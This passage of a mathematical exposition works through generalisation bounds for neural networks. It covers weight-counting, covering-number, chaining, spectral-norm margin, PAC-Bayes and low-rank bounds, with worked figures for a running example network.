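The output range matters more in regression, where the scale of the errors is part of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a sufficient sample size for a finite class $H$ and a loss with values in $[a,b]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the function with the lowest training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class if

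$$m\ge\frac{2(b-a)^2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the range of the loss therefore cuts the required sample to a quarter.

Limiting the count is more useful. Suppose that every weight is a whole number of grid steps, and that the absolute values of all the weights add up to at most $k$ steps. We can reach any such setting from zero in $k$ moves, where each move adds a step to one weight, subtracts a step from one weight, or does nothing. There are $2P+1$ choices for each move, so there are at most $(2P+1)^k$ settings, and

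$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le R\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln(2P+1)}{m}}.$$

The number of weights now appears only inside a logarithm. For the running network with $k=1{,}000$, the bound is 0.59.

This count is wasteful because the order of the moves doesn't matter, so it includes most settings many times over. The exact number of settings is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(P,k)}\binom Pi\binom ki2^i.$$

Here $i$ is the number of nonzero weights. The three factors count the ways to choose which weights are nonzero, to divide at most $k$ steps among them, and to choose their signs. With the exact count, the bound at $k=1{,}000$ falls from 0.59 to 0.40.

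A limit of 1,000 steps forces at least 19,100 of the 20,100 weights to be zero. At $k=20{,}100$, an average of one step per weight, the exact count is equivalent to about 2.5 bits per weight and gives a bound of 1.09. At an average of ten steps per weight, it is equivalent to 5.8 bits per weight and gives a bound of 1.64. The simpler formula does much worse at these two values of $k$, and it improves on the 8-bit count only when $k$ is below about 10,500, an average of half a step per weight.

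For a fixed ℓ1 norm, halving the grid step doubles $k$ and multiplies the simpler bound by $\sqrt2$, whereas going from 8 bits to 9 raises the bit-counting bound by only 6%. A norm limit on a grid is thus mainly a way to exploit sparsity. Like the list of allowed values, $k$ must be fixed before training, but a union bound over 10,000 candidate values of $k$ adds only $\ln10{,}000\approx9.2$ to the logarithm of the count.

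### Bounds on the error rate

The margin bound on the error rate of the network in our running example is vacuous unless the complexity is below 0.49, but for a finite class we can avoid margins. Each network gives one classifier, the sign of its output, so there are no more classifiers than networks. The complexity of these classifiers satisfies the same bound with $R=1$, and their generalisation gap is at most that bound plus 0.020. For one-bit weights, the gap is therefore at most 0.70.

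The direct argument from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound also applies, and it gives 0.34.

A network with no training errors has a better bound still. A classifier with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ labels all $m$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. A union bound over $N$ classifiers then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier with no training errors has an error rate of at most

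$$\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains the improvement by noting that the proof only has to rule out that a bad classifier fits the whole sample by luck, rather than estimate every classifier's error accurately. For one-bit weights, the bound is 0.23.

The table compares the three bounds for a network with no training errors, with $m=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$.

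| Class | $\ln N$ | Massart's lemma | Hoeffding and union bound | No-training-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 111,458 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 1 bit per weight | 13,932 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| At most 1,000 steps, simple count | 10,602 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| At most 1,000 steps, exact count | 4,690 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Massart's lemma gives the worst bound in every row. Its advantage over the direct argument is that it is more useful for infinite classes. With 8-bit weights, the direct argument bounds the error rate by 0.96, which is not vacuous because it is below 1, but is still worse than guessing.

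The strong result in the bottom row assumes that a network with so few nonzero weights can fit all 60,000 labels. A smaller class has a smaller estimation error, but its best member may have a higher error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the bias-complexity tradeoff.

### Different weights, same function

Many weight settings compute the same function, so $2^{bP}$ overstates the number of distinct functions. If we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The running network has two hidden layers of 100 units each, so its hidden units can be ordered in $(100!)^2$, or about $10^{316}$, ways. The rescaling that relu allows between whole layers also works between a single unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

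There are about $10^{48{,}406}$ settings of the 8-bit weights, so dividing by $10^{316}$ still leaves about $10^{48{,}090}$, and the bound falls only from 1.93 to 1.92. For one-bit weights it falls from 0.68 to 0.66. These reduced bounds are slightly too low, because a setting in which two units have identical weights has fewer distinct orderings.

Rescaling helps less when the weights lie on a grid, since a multiple of an allowed value may not be allowed. If the only weights are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, no rescaling is possible. Even if rescaling removed one 8-bit weight for each of the 200 hidden units, the bound would fall only to 1.91.

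Researchers have worked out the effect most fully for real-valued weights, where they count the networks needed to approximate every function in the class to within $\varepsilon$. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) uses the fact that reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes. In a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, the units can therefore be sorted so that their biases are in descending order. The settings with sorted biases still produce every function in the class, but they fill only $1/h!$ of the volume of the weight space.

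*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) also accounts for rescaling. For a fixed architecture with $P$ weights and biases and $H$ hidden units, the earlier bound on the count grows like $\varepsilon^{-P}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The paper reduces this rate to $\varepsilon^{-(P-H)}$ and also divides by the number of permutations. In its example of a single layer of 128 units, permutations reduce the count by a factor of about $4\times10^{215}$, and rescaling reduces it by another factor of $10^{256}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

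The exponent still shrinks by only a small fraction in most networks. This fraction is close to one third for a network with one hidden layer and a single input, but only about $1/(h+1)$ for a deep network of constant width $h$. Deng and colleagues call both reductions "lower-order corrections in wide networks".

Deng and colleagues show that if a transformation is smooth in a strong sense and preserves the network's function at every weight setting, it must combine permutations with rescalings, so no other symmetry of this kind could remove far more duplicates. They also prove a lower bound on the count with the same exponent $P-H$, so no way of removing duplicates could reduce the exponent further.

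Some settings can have many more duplicates. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) show in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that functions a narrow network can compute correspond to especially many settings of a wider one. A bound can use this by giving such functions shorter descriptions, but a plain count treats all functions alike.

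### Published bounds for finite precision

*Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer, 2024) puts the inputs and outputs, rather than the weights, on a finite grid. Its bound covers every function with a bounded Lipschitz constant on the grid, so the number of weights doesn't matter. For a network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms bounds this constant.

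The proof compares the sample with the true distribution using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The generalisation gap is at most a constant times this distance. To bound the distance, Kratsios and colleagues map the grid into a Euclidean space of some dimension $q$. With $q=1$ the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, but its constant grows in proportion to the number of grid points. With $q\ge3$ it shrinks only like $m^{-1/q}$, usually with a much smaller constant. All these bounds hold, so one can choose the smallest for a given sample size $m$.

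This improves on a standard Rademacher bound for Lipschitz functions of $d$ real inputs, which shrinks like $m^{-1/(d+3)}$, but it is still vacuous for the running network. With 100 inputs, even two possible values per input give $2^{100}$ grid points, which makes the constant for $q=1$ enormous. At $q=100$, the factor $m^{-1/q}$ is still 0.90 with 60,000 examples. The bounds for the intermediate dimensions are also vacuous.

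*Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits in the weights, beginning with Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over $2^{bP}$ models. Its theorem for independent data omits a factor of 2 in the denominator that appears in the proof. The stated bound is still valid, but it is larger than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt2$. For the running network with one-bit weights, the stated bound is 0.48, while the proof supports 0.34.

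Their main results concern time series, in which successive observations depend on each other. They assume that this dependence weakens as observations get further apart in time, and evaluate the training loss on only every $a$-th observation. These observations are nearly independent, but the effective sample size falls to $m/a$. When the training loss is small, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to $1/m$, much like the bound for classifiers with no training errors.

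The first example is a model with one 32-bit parameter, trained on 200,000 observations with a squared loss capped at 36. At $a=21$ the bound on the expected loss is 1.77, compared with 4.68 for a more standard method that divides the series into blocks. The training loss is about 0.97. Hardly any model could do better, since the noise has variance 1, so the bound is within a factor of two of the true expected loss.

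The second example compares bit counting with norms. The model switches between three linear rules and has 12 parameters of 32 bits each, or 384 bits. It is fitted to 80,000 observations. An earlier bound based on Rademacher complexity and the norm of the parameters limits the gap to 27.8, even when it uses the true norm. The two bit-counting bounds limit it to 19.2 and 10.4. All three are below the cap of 36, but they are very large for a system whose noise has only a thousandth of the signal's power. The comparison favours counting because the model has so few parameters.

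*Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same count to networks trained on an Ising machine, hardware that searches for the best setting of many two-valued variables. Its sample-size formula matches the one from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, with $2^{bP}$ as the class size. With one-bit weights, the running network would need about 2.8 million examples to guarantee an error rate within 0.1 of the lowest in the class. With 8-bit weights, it would need about 22 million.

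Li and colleagues use the inequality, which they don't present as new, because the same number, $bP$, also determines how many variables the hardware needs. Extra bits can make the best available network more accurate, but they increase both the required sample size and the size of the optimisation problem. Very low precision can still work well in practice. Their method reached 94.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, at 1.1-bit precision.

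Rounding the weights doesn't always make learning easier. *Why ReLU?* (2026) gives a class and a data distribution for which a fixed number of examples is enough with exact real numbers, but after rounding to finite precision, the number needed grows at least linearly with the number of bits $b$. The example is artificial, but it shows that the linear dependence on $b$ in these sample sizes is sometimes necessary. It also shows that an infinite class can be easy to learn, which a count of weight settings cannot explain.

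## Replacing real-valued weights by a finite set of networks

Even on a fixed sample, networks with real-valued weights produce infinitely many output vectors, so Massart's lemma does not apply to them directly. But nearby weights give nearly the same outputs, so we can choose a finite set of networks, called a cover, such that the outputs of every network in the class lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the outputs of some network in the cover.

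Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the cover, and moving from a network to its nearest member of the cover changes the average correlation with any signs by at most $\varepsilon$. If the cover has $N$ members with outputs in $[-1,1]$, then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

The remaining work is to find out how large $N$ must be.

### How far a change in the weights moves the output

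Suppose that layer $j$ has spectral norm at most $s_j$, and write $\Pi=s_1s_2\cdots s_L$. Replace the weight matrices one at a time, changing layer $j$ by at most $\varepsilon_j$ in spectral norm and keeping it within its norm limit. For an input of length at most 1, the vector that enters layer $j$ has length at most $s_1\cdots s_{j-1}$. The change therefore moves the output of that layer by at most $\varepsilon_j$ times this length, and the later layers stretch the difference by at most $s_{j+1}\cdots s_L$. Adding up the $L$ replacements gives

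$$|f_W(x)-f_{W'}(x)|\le\sum_{j=1}^L\varepsilon_j\prod_{i\ne j}s_i.$$

If inputs have length up to $B$, the right side is multiplied by $B$. If each layer contributes at most an equal share $\varepsilon/L$ of the error, then $\varepsilon_j=\varepsilon s_j/(L\Pi)$. In the running example, where each layer's spectral norm is at most 2, setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ means that each weight matrix must be within 0.0083 of some matrix in the cover, about 0.4% of the norm limit.

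A volume argument bounds the number of matrices needed for one layer. Choose as many matrices as possible from the norm ball of radius $s_j$ so that any two are more than $\varepsilon_j$ apart. Every other matrix in the ball is then within $\varepsilon_j$ of a chosen one, since otherwise we could have added it. Balls of radius $\varepsilon_j/2$ around the chosen matrices do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $s_j+\varepsilon_j/2$. In a space of $d$ dimensions, one for each weight, there is room for at most $(1+2s_j/\varepsilon_j)^d$ of them. Multiplying over the layers gives

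$$\ln N\le P\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{2L\Pi}{\varepsilon}\Bigr),\qquad \hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2P}{m}\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{2L\Pi}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)}.$$

*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) builds its parameter-counting bound from spectral-norm covers of this kind. The weight matrix of each layer must also satisfy a bound on a second norm, which matrices in the cover may violate. Replacing each matrix in the cover with a nearby one that satisfies both bounds fixes this and at most doubles the error.

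For the running example network with spectral norms of 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the complexity bound is 2.13. The cover is about as large as the class of networks with 8.9 bits per weight, so the bound for real-valued weights is only slightly higher than the 1.93 for 8-bit weights. The bound also depends little on $\varepsilon$, staying between 2.11 and 2.15 for $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.3.

The bound depends on the norms only through a logarithm. Raising the spectral norms to 20 makes their product 1,000 times as large but raises the bound only to 3.06, and lowering them to 1 reduces it only to 1.76. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) describes this as typical of covering numbers, whose logarithm usually grows like the dimension of the set times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Bringing the complexity of the running network below 0.49 would take about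 1.6 million examples, or roughly 80 per weight.

Because this cover does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound can also bound the error rate directly. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) sketches this proof for a general set of weights, with the Minkowski dimension, the rate at which $\ln N$ grows relative to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, in place of $P$. For the running network with margin threshold $\gamma=1$ and zero training loss, the direct argument bounds the error rate by 1.17 at the best choice of $\varepsilon$. This is much lower than the 4.26 from doubling 2.13, but still vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

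### Chaining

Chaining is easiest to see on a set of two tight clusters far apart, which no single shift can handle. One such set contains a sign vector $b$ on 100 examples, its negative $-b$, and the 200 vectors that differ from one of these two in a single coordinate. Massart's lemma gives this set of 202 vectors a bound of 0.33.

Describing each vector in two steps works better. The first step chooses a centre, either $b$ or $-b$, and the lemma bounds its contribution by 0.12. The second step adds the difference between the vector and that centre. There are 201 possible differences, but none is longer than 2, so they contribute at most 0.065. The total bound is 0.18, and the true complexity is about 0.10.

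Chaining repeats this at every scale. Measure the distance between two functions by the root-mean-square difference of their outputs on the sample, and take covers with accuracies $1,\frac12,\frac14$ and so on. For outputs in $[-1,1]$, the zero function alone is a cover with accuracy 1. Let $v_k$ be the member nearest to $f$ in the cover with accuracy $2^{-k}$, which has $N_k$ members. Then

$$f=(f-v_K)+\sum_{k=1}^K(v_k-v_{k-1}),\qquad v_0=0.$$

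Each step $v_k-v_{k-1}$ has root-mean-square size at most $2^{-k}+2^{-(k-1)}=3\cdot2^{-k}$, and there are at most $N_kN_{k-1}\le N_k^2$ such steps. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution by

$$3\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_k^2}{m}}=6\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_k}{m}}.$$

Coarse steps are long but there are few of them, while fine steps are numerous but short. Summing over the scales and comparing the sum with an integral gives Dudley's entropy integral, here with the constants of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*:

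$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\right).$$

Chaining gives a worse bound than a single cover when the cover comes from counting parameters. For the running network, the chaining integral gives a bound of about 15, compared with 2.13 from one cover. This is because the constant 12 increases the bound far more than chaining reduces it when $\ln N$ grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. Chaining is much more valuable when $\ln N$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for covers based on norms.

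### A cover whose size depends on norms

A cover can be much smaller if it needs to match only the outputs on the sample, and only on average. Bartlett and colleagues construct one by random sampling, using an argument due to Maurey. Let $b_j$ be the sum, over the units of layer $j$, of the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights. (In the literature this is the $(2,1)$ norm of the transposed weight matrix.)

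The first layer's inputs have length at most 1, and its output on the sample is a sum of contributions from single weights, each connecting one input to one unit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square sizes of these contributions add up to at most $b_1$. Suppose we draw $k$ contributions at random, with probabilities proportional to their sizes, rescale each one so that its size equals the sum of all the sizes, and average them. The expected result is the true output, and the expected squared error is at most $b_1^2/k$. Some draw has squared error no larger than this, so $k=\lceil b_1^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ is enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$.

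Each draw picks one of $D$ inputs, one of $h$ units and a sign, so there are at most $(2Dh)^k$ results, and

$$\ln N\le\left\lceil\frac{b_1^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2Dh).$$

Sampling replaces a dense matrix of real weights with a sparse one whose weights are whole multiples of a grid step. The size of the resulting finite set is essentially the number of networks at most $k$ steps from zero, where $k$ depends on the norm. The width enters the complexity bound only through a logarithm.

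Whether the new cover is smaller than the one from counting parameters depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. For a 100 by 100 matrix with every entry equal to 0.01, $b=10$ and the spectral norm is 1. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the sampling argument gives $\ln N\approx4{,}000$, compared with 16,000 from counting parameters. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the corresponding values are 99,000 and 30,000.

For a deep network, the proof first covers the outputs of layer 1 on the sample. It then covers the outputs of layer 2 separately for each member of the first cover, and so on for later layers. The sizes of the covers therefore multiply. Each layer adds an error of its own, which is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. Earlier proofs covered all the weight matrices directly, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that this introduces a factor of the number of parameters.

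Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, explains why this proof seems to need the spectral norm. Massart's lemma uses the Euclidean length of vectors, so the covers must use it too, and the spectral norm limits how much each layer can increase the Euclidean length of an error.

The proof can divide the error unequally between layers. If layer $j$ receives a share $\alpha_j$ of the total error $\varepsilon$, its cover has log-size proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^2/\alpha_j^2$. The sum of these is smallest when $\alpha_j$ is proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$, which explains the unusual exponents in the result:

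$$\ln N\le\frac{C^2\ln(2h^2)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\Pi\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Bigl(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\Bigr)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $h$ is at least the number of inputs. The proof has a small gap, because sampled matrices may exceed the norm limits that the next layer's bound relies on. Moving them back inside the limits at most doubles the error at each layer, and therefore the final bound.

A single cover of this kind, with the best choice of $\varepsilon$, gives a complexity bound that shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$. Chaining improves the rate to $(\ln m)/\sqrt m$. Because this cover depends on the sample, the direct argument from Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, and the proof needs symmetrisation.

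### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Putting the cover into Dudley's integral and then into the margin bound gives the main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. For norm limits fixed in advance and inputs of length at most 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le\text{average margin cost}+\frac8m+\frac{72\,\ln(2h)\ln m}{\gamma\sqrt m}\,C+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

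A union bound over a grid of possible limits extends the result to norms measured after training. It doubles the constant to 144 and adds small terms.

The bound contains the ratio $\Pi/\gamma$, where $\Pi$ is the product inside $C$ that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant and $\gamma$ is the margin threshold. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains why a margin bound must include a factor like $\Pi$. Multiplying all the weights by a large constant can make every margin arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. A bound that improved with the margin alone would therefore guarantee almost perfect generalisation for any network that fits its training data.

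The ratio $b_j/s_j$ measures how widely a layer spreads its weights over different units and directions. It is 1 if only one unit has nonzero incoming weights, and it reaches $h$ for the identity matrix. Apart from this ratio, width affects the bound only through $\ln(2h)$. The factor $\ln m$ comes from chaining.

The theorem also allows a reference matrix $M_j$ for each layer, provided we choose it before seeing the data. The norm $b_j$ then applies to $W_j-M_j$, while $s_j$ still applies to $W_j$. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity is a sensible reference. The initial weights are another common choice, and they help if training changes only a few units.

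No choice of weights gives the network in the running example a useful bound. A network with zero training loss has outputs of at least $\gamma$, so $\Pi/\gamma$ is at least 1. Each ratio $b_j/s_j$ is also at least 1, so $C/\gamma$ is at least $3^{3/2}\approx5.2$, and the complexity term is at least 89. Much of that value comes from rounding in the proof. Repeating the calculation for a single output, with the best $\alpha$ in Dudley's integral, reduces the minimum to about 4. Even then, with the most favourable weights, the bound would be vacuous with fewer than about 3.5 million examples.

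Constants matter less for comparing networks, and Bartlett and colleagues mainly used the bound for this. They studied how margins divided by $C$ change with the data and during training.

### A version based on random perturbations

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound without covers. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from a prior distribution fixed before the data are drawn.

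The prior is a Gaussian distribution centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. The random predictor is the trained network with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance added to every weight. If $w$ is the vector of trained weights, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so more noise means a smaller penalty. But the noise must be small enough that, with probability at least one half, every output changes by less than $\gamma/4$ on every allowed input. Predictions with a large enough margin then stay the same, and the bound for the noisy network carries over to the original one.

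To find the largest acceptable $\sigma$, they use a perturbation bound much like the one for covers. Noisy weights may exceed the original norms, by a factor of at most $1+1/L$ in each layer, and over $L$ layers this costs a factor of at most $e$. An $h$ by $h$ matrix of Gaussian noise has a Frobenius norm of about $\sigma h$, but its spectral norm is only of order $\sigma\sqrt h$, up to a logarithmic factor. The network can therefore tolerate much more noise than its number of weights might suggest. Apart from constants, logarithms and the confidence term, the resulting bound on the gap is

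$$\frac{\Pi}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;L\sqrt h\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|W_j\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and $\|W_j\|$ the spectral norm. The squared ratio of the two, often called the stable rank, lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix.

When this proof appeared, neither bound was always better. The first version of the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of absolute weights in place of $b_j$, which is large for dense matrices. Their revised version is, up to logarithmic factors, never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, because $b_j\le\sqrt h\,\|W_j\|_F$. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper.

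The table gives the factor that multiplies $\Pi/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ in each bound, omitting constants and logarithms. Both hidden-layer matrices of the running network have the stated form, and the output layer always has ratio 1.

| Hidden-layer matrices | $b_j/s_j$ | Bartlett and colleagues | Neyshabur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one unit with nonzero incoming weights | 1 | 5.2 | 52 |
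| Every entry 0.01 | 10 | 33 | 52 |
| Entries 0.1 with random signs | about 50 | 149 | 214 |
| Identity | 100 | 293 | 425 |

The corresponding factor in the parameter-counting bound is $\sqrt P\approx142$, and the norm product appears there only inside a logarithm. For weights with random signs, norm-based bounds therefore have no advantage over parameter counting at this size. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude more generally that norm-based bounds can beat parameter counting only if the weights have some special structure, such as many similar units, low rank or sparsity.

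Both bounds also grow with depth when the norm product is fixed. Golowich and colleagues observe that every ratio in the sums is at least 1, so the bounds grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{L^3/m}$ and $\sqrt{L^3h/m}$. Yang incorrectly argues that moving the spectral norms inside the sum removes the factor $L^{3/2}$ from the first bound. That step only rewrites the same quantity. Each term of the new sum is still at least $\Pi^{2/3}$, so the quantity is at least $L^{3/2}\Pi$.

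Researchers still use the PAC-Bayes version as a starting point. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates it, with the same independent Gaussian noise on every weight, as part of a more general treatment.

### Low-rank weight matrices

Parameter counting gives a bound with a large factor $P$ but only a weak dependence on the norms, while the spectral bounds scale with the product of the norms but depend less directly on size. The two approaches can be combined when the weight matrices have low rank. A 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 is the product of a 100 by 5 matrix and a 5 by 100 matrix, which have 1,000 entries in total. If both hidden-layer matrices of the running network have rank 5, we can treat it as a five-layer network with 2,100 weights and apply the parameter-counting cover. With the same norm product of 8 and $\varepsilon=0.1$,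 the complexity bound falls from 2.13 to 0.78. The direct argument then bounds the error rate of a network with zero training loss at $\gamma=1$ by 0.42 instead of 1.17.

This calculation requires exact low rank, but trained matrices usually have many small, nonzero singular values. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) measures approximate rank with the sum $\sum_k\sigma_k^p$ for some $p$ between 0 and 2. The $p$-th root of this sum is the Schatten $p$ quasi-norm. The sum approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0 and equals the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$.

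Small values of $p$ arise naturally in deep networks without activation functions. Ledent and colleagues quote a theorem that when a matrix $A$ is written as a product of $L$ sufficiently wide weight matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared weights is $L\sum_k\sigma_k(A)^{2/L}$. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it effectively penalises the singular values of the product with $p=2/L$, which favours low rank more strongly as depth increases. Other work they cite finds a similar tendency in networks with activation functions.

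To cover one layer, the proof splits each matrix at a threshold $\tau$. If $\sum_k\sigma_k^p\le M^p$, then at most $(M/\tau)^p$ singular values exceed $\tau$. The part of the matrix with these large values has low rank, so it has few parameters, and a parameter-counting cover is small. The remaining part may have full rank, but its Frobenius norm is at most $\tau$ times the square root of the smaller dimension, so a norm-based cover is efficient. A higher threshold shrinks the first cover and enlarges the second. For a layer with $h_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $h_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the best compromise gives, up to constants and logarithms and for inputs of length at most 1,

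$$\ln N\lesssim(h_{\text{in}}+h_{\text{out}})\left(\frac M\varepsilon\right)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

At $p=0$ this is the number of parameters of a low-rank matrix. At $p=2$ it is $(h_{\text{in}}+h_{\text{out}})M/\varepsilon$, roughly the geometric mean of a parameter count and a norm-based log-size of $M^2/\varepsilon^2$. The bound is therefore never purely norm-based, and Ledent and colleagues list the remaining dependence on dimension as a limitation.

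In a deep network, layer $j$ contributes an effective number of parameters equal to

$$\Pi^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\left(\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{\sigma_k}{s_j}\Bigr)^p\right)^{\frac2{p+2}}(h_{\text{in}}+h_{\text{out}})^{1+\frac p{p+2}}.$$

The main term of the bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{L/m}$ times the square root of the sum of these contributions. When $p>0$, it also has factors that depend on $L$ and the margin. For layers of width $h$ and rank $r$, the required sample size with $p=0$ is of order $hrL^2$, compared with $h^2L^2$ from plain parameter counting.

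Suppose a hidden layer of the running network has singular values $2,1,\frac12,\frac14$ and so on, and the norm product is 8. The layer has rank 100, so at $p=0$ it counts as 20,000 parameters, twice its actual number of weights. At $p=2$ it counts as about 26,000, mainly because of the norm product. At $p=\frac14$ it counts as only about 2,900. The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, so we can choose the best $p$ for each layer after training.

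Ledent and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms with the largest activation measured on the training data, which is usually much smaller. Their bounds have more logarithmic factors than the one in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024), which applies a chain rule for Gaussian complexity, defined like Rademacher complexity but with Gaussian multipliers instead of random signs. The chain rule prevents factors of rank and dimension from multiplying across layers, but it introduces a constant factor for every layer. Ledent and colleagues estimate this constant to be at least 11, so a three-layer network would have a factor of at least 1,331.

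## Bounds built layer by layer from ℓ1 and Frobenius norms

Peeling bounds the complexity of a network with $L$ layers by that of a network with $L-1$ layers, and repeats this step until only the inputs are left. This requires no cover. If the limits are on row ℓ1 norms, the last step applies Massart's lemma to the finite set of input coordinates.

### One linear unit

Take linear predictors $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\sum_j|w_j|\le M$. For a given string of signs, let $v=\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so that the sum to maximise is $w\cdot v$. Every unit of weight spent on coordinate $j$ adds at most $|v_j|$, so the best response puts all the weight on the coordinate where $|v_j|$ is largest:

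$$\max_{\|w\|_1\le M}w\cdot v=M\max_j|v_j|.$$

The right side is a maximum over $D$ vectors, one for each input coordinate, and their negatives. Applying Massart's lemma to these $2D$ vectors gives the same bound as the convex-hull argument, $MB\sqrt{2\ln(2D)/m}$, where $B$ is the largest input coordinate.

If the Euclidean norm is limited instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces the lemma. The maximum is $M\|v\|$, which involves no choice among coordinates, so $D$ does not appear in the bound of $M/\sqrt m$ for inputs of length at most 1.

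Which bound is smaller depends on the weights. Suppose every input coordinate is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, so that $B=0.1$, and each input has length 1. For a predictor with a single nonzero weight, the two norms are equal and the ℓ1 bound is about a third of the Euclidean one. For 100 equal weights, the ℓ1 norm is ten times the Euclidean norm, and the ℓ1 bound is about three times the Euclidean one. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive sharp bounds for both norm constraints from a single analysis.

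Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, also cover the ℓp norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. For $1<p\le2$, the bound is $M\sqrt{\min(p^*,4\ln(2D))/m}$ times the largest $\ell_{p^*}$ norm of an input, where $p^*=p/(p-1)$. For $p>2$, their bound shrinks only as $m^{-1/p}$.

### Peeling off a layer

Now let each unit of layer $j$ have incoming weights with ℓ1 norm at most $M_j$, and let $F_j$ be the set of functions that one unit of layer $j$ can compute before relu is applied. A member of $F_j$ has the form

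$$f(x)=\sum_kw_k\,\mathrm{relu}(g_k(x)),\qquad\sum_k|w_k|\le M_j,\quad g_k\in F_{j-1}.$$

For fixed signs and fixed $g_k$, this is the linear problem again, with the units of layer $j-1$ as coordinates. The best response puts the whole weight $M_j$ on the unit whose output best matches the signs or their negatives. That unit can compute any function in $F_{j-1}$, so

$$\sup_{f\in F_j}\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)\le M_j\sup_{g\in F_{j-1}}\left|\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathrm{relu}(g(x_i))\right|.$$

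The number of units no longer appears. A layer with a million units gives the same bound as a layer with one.

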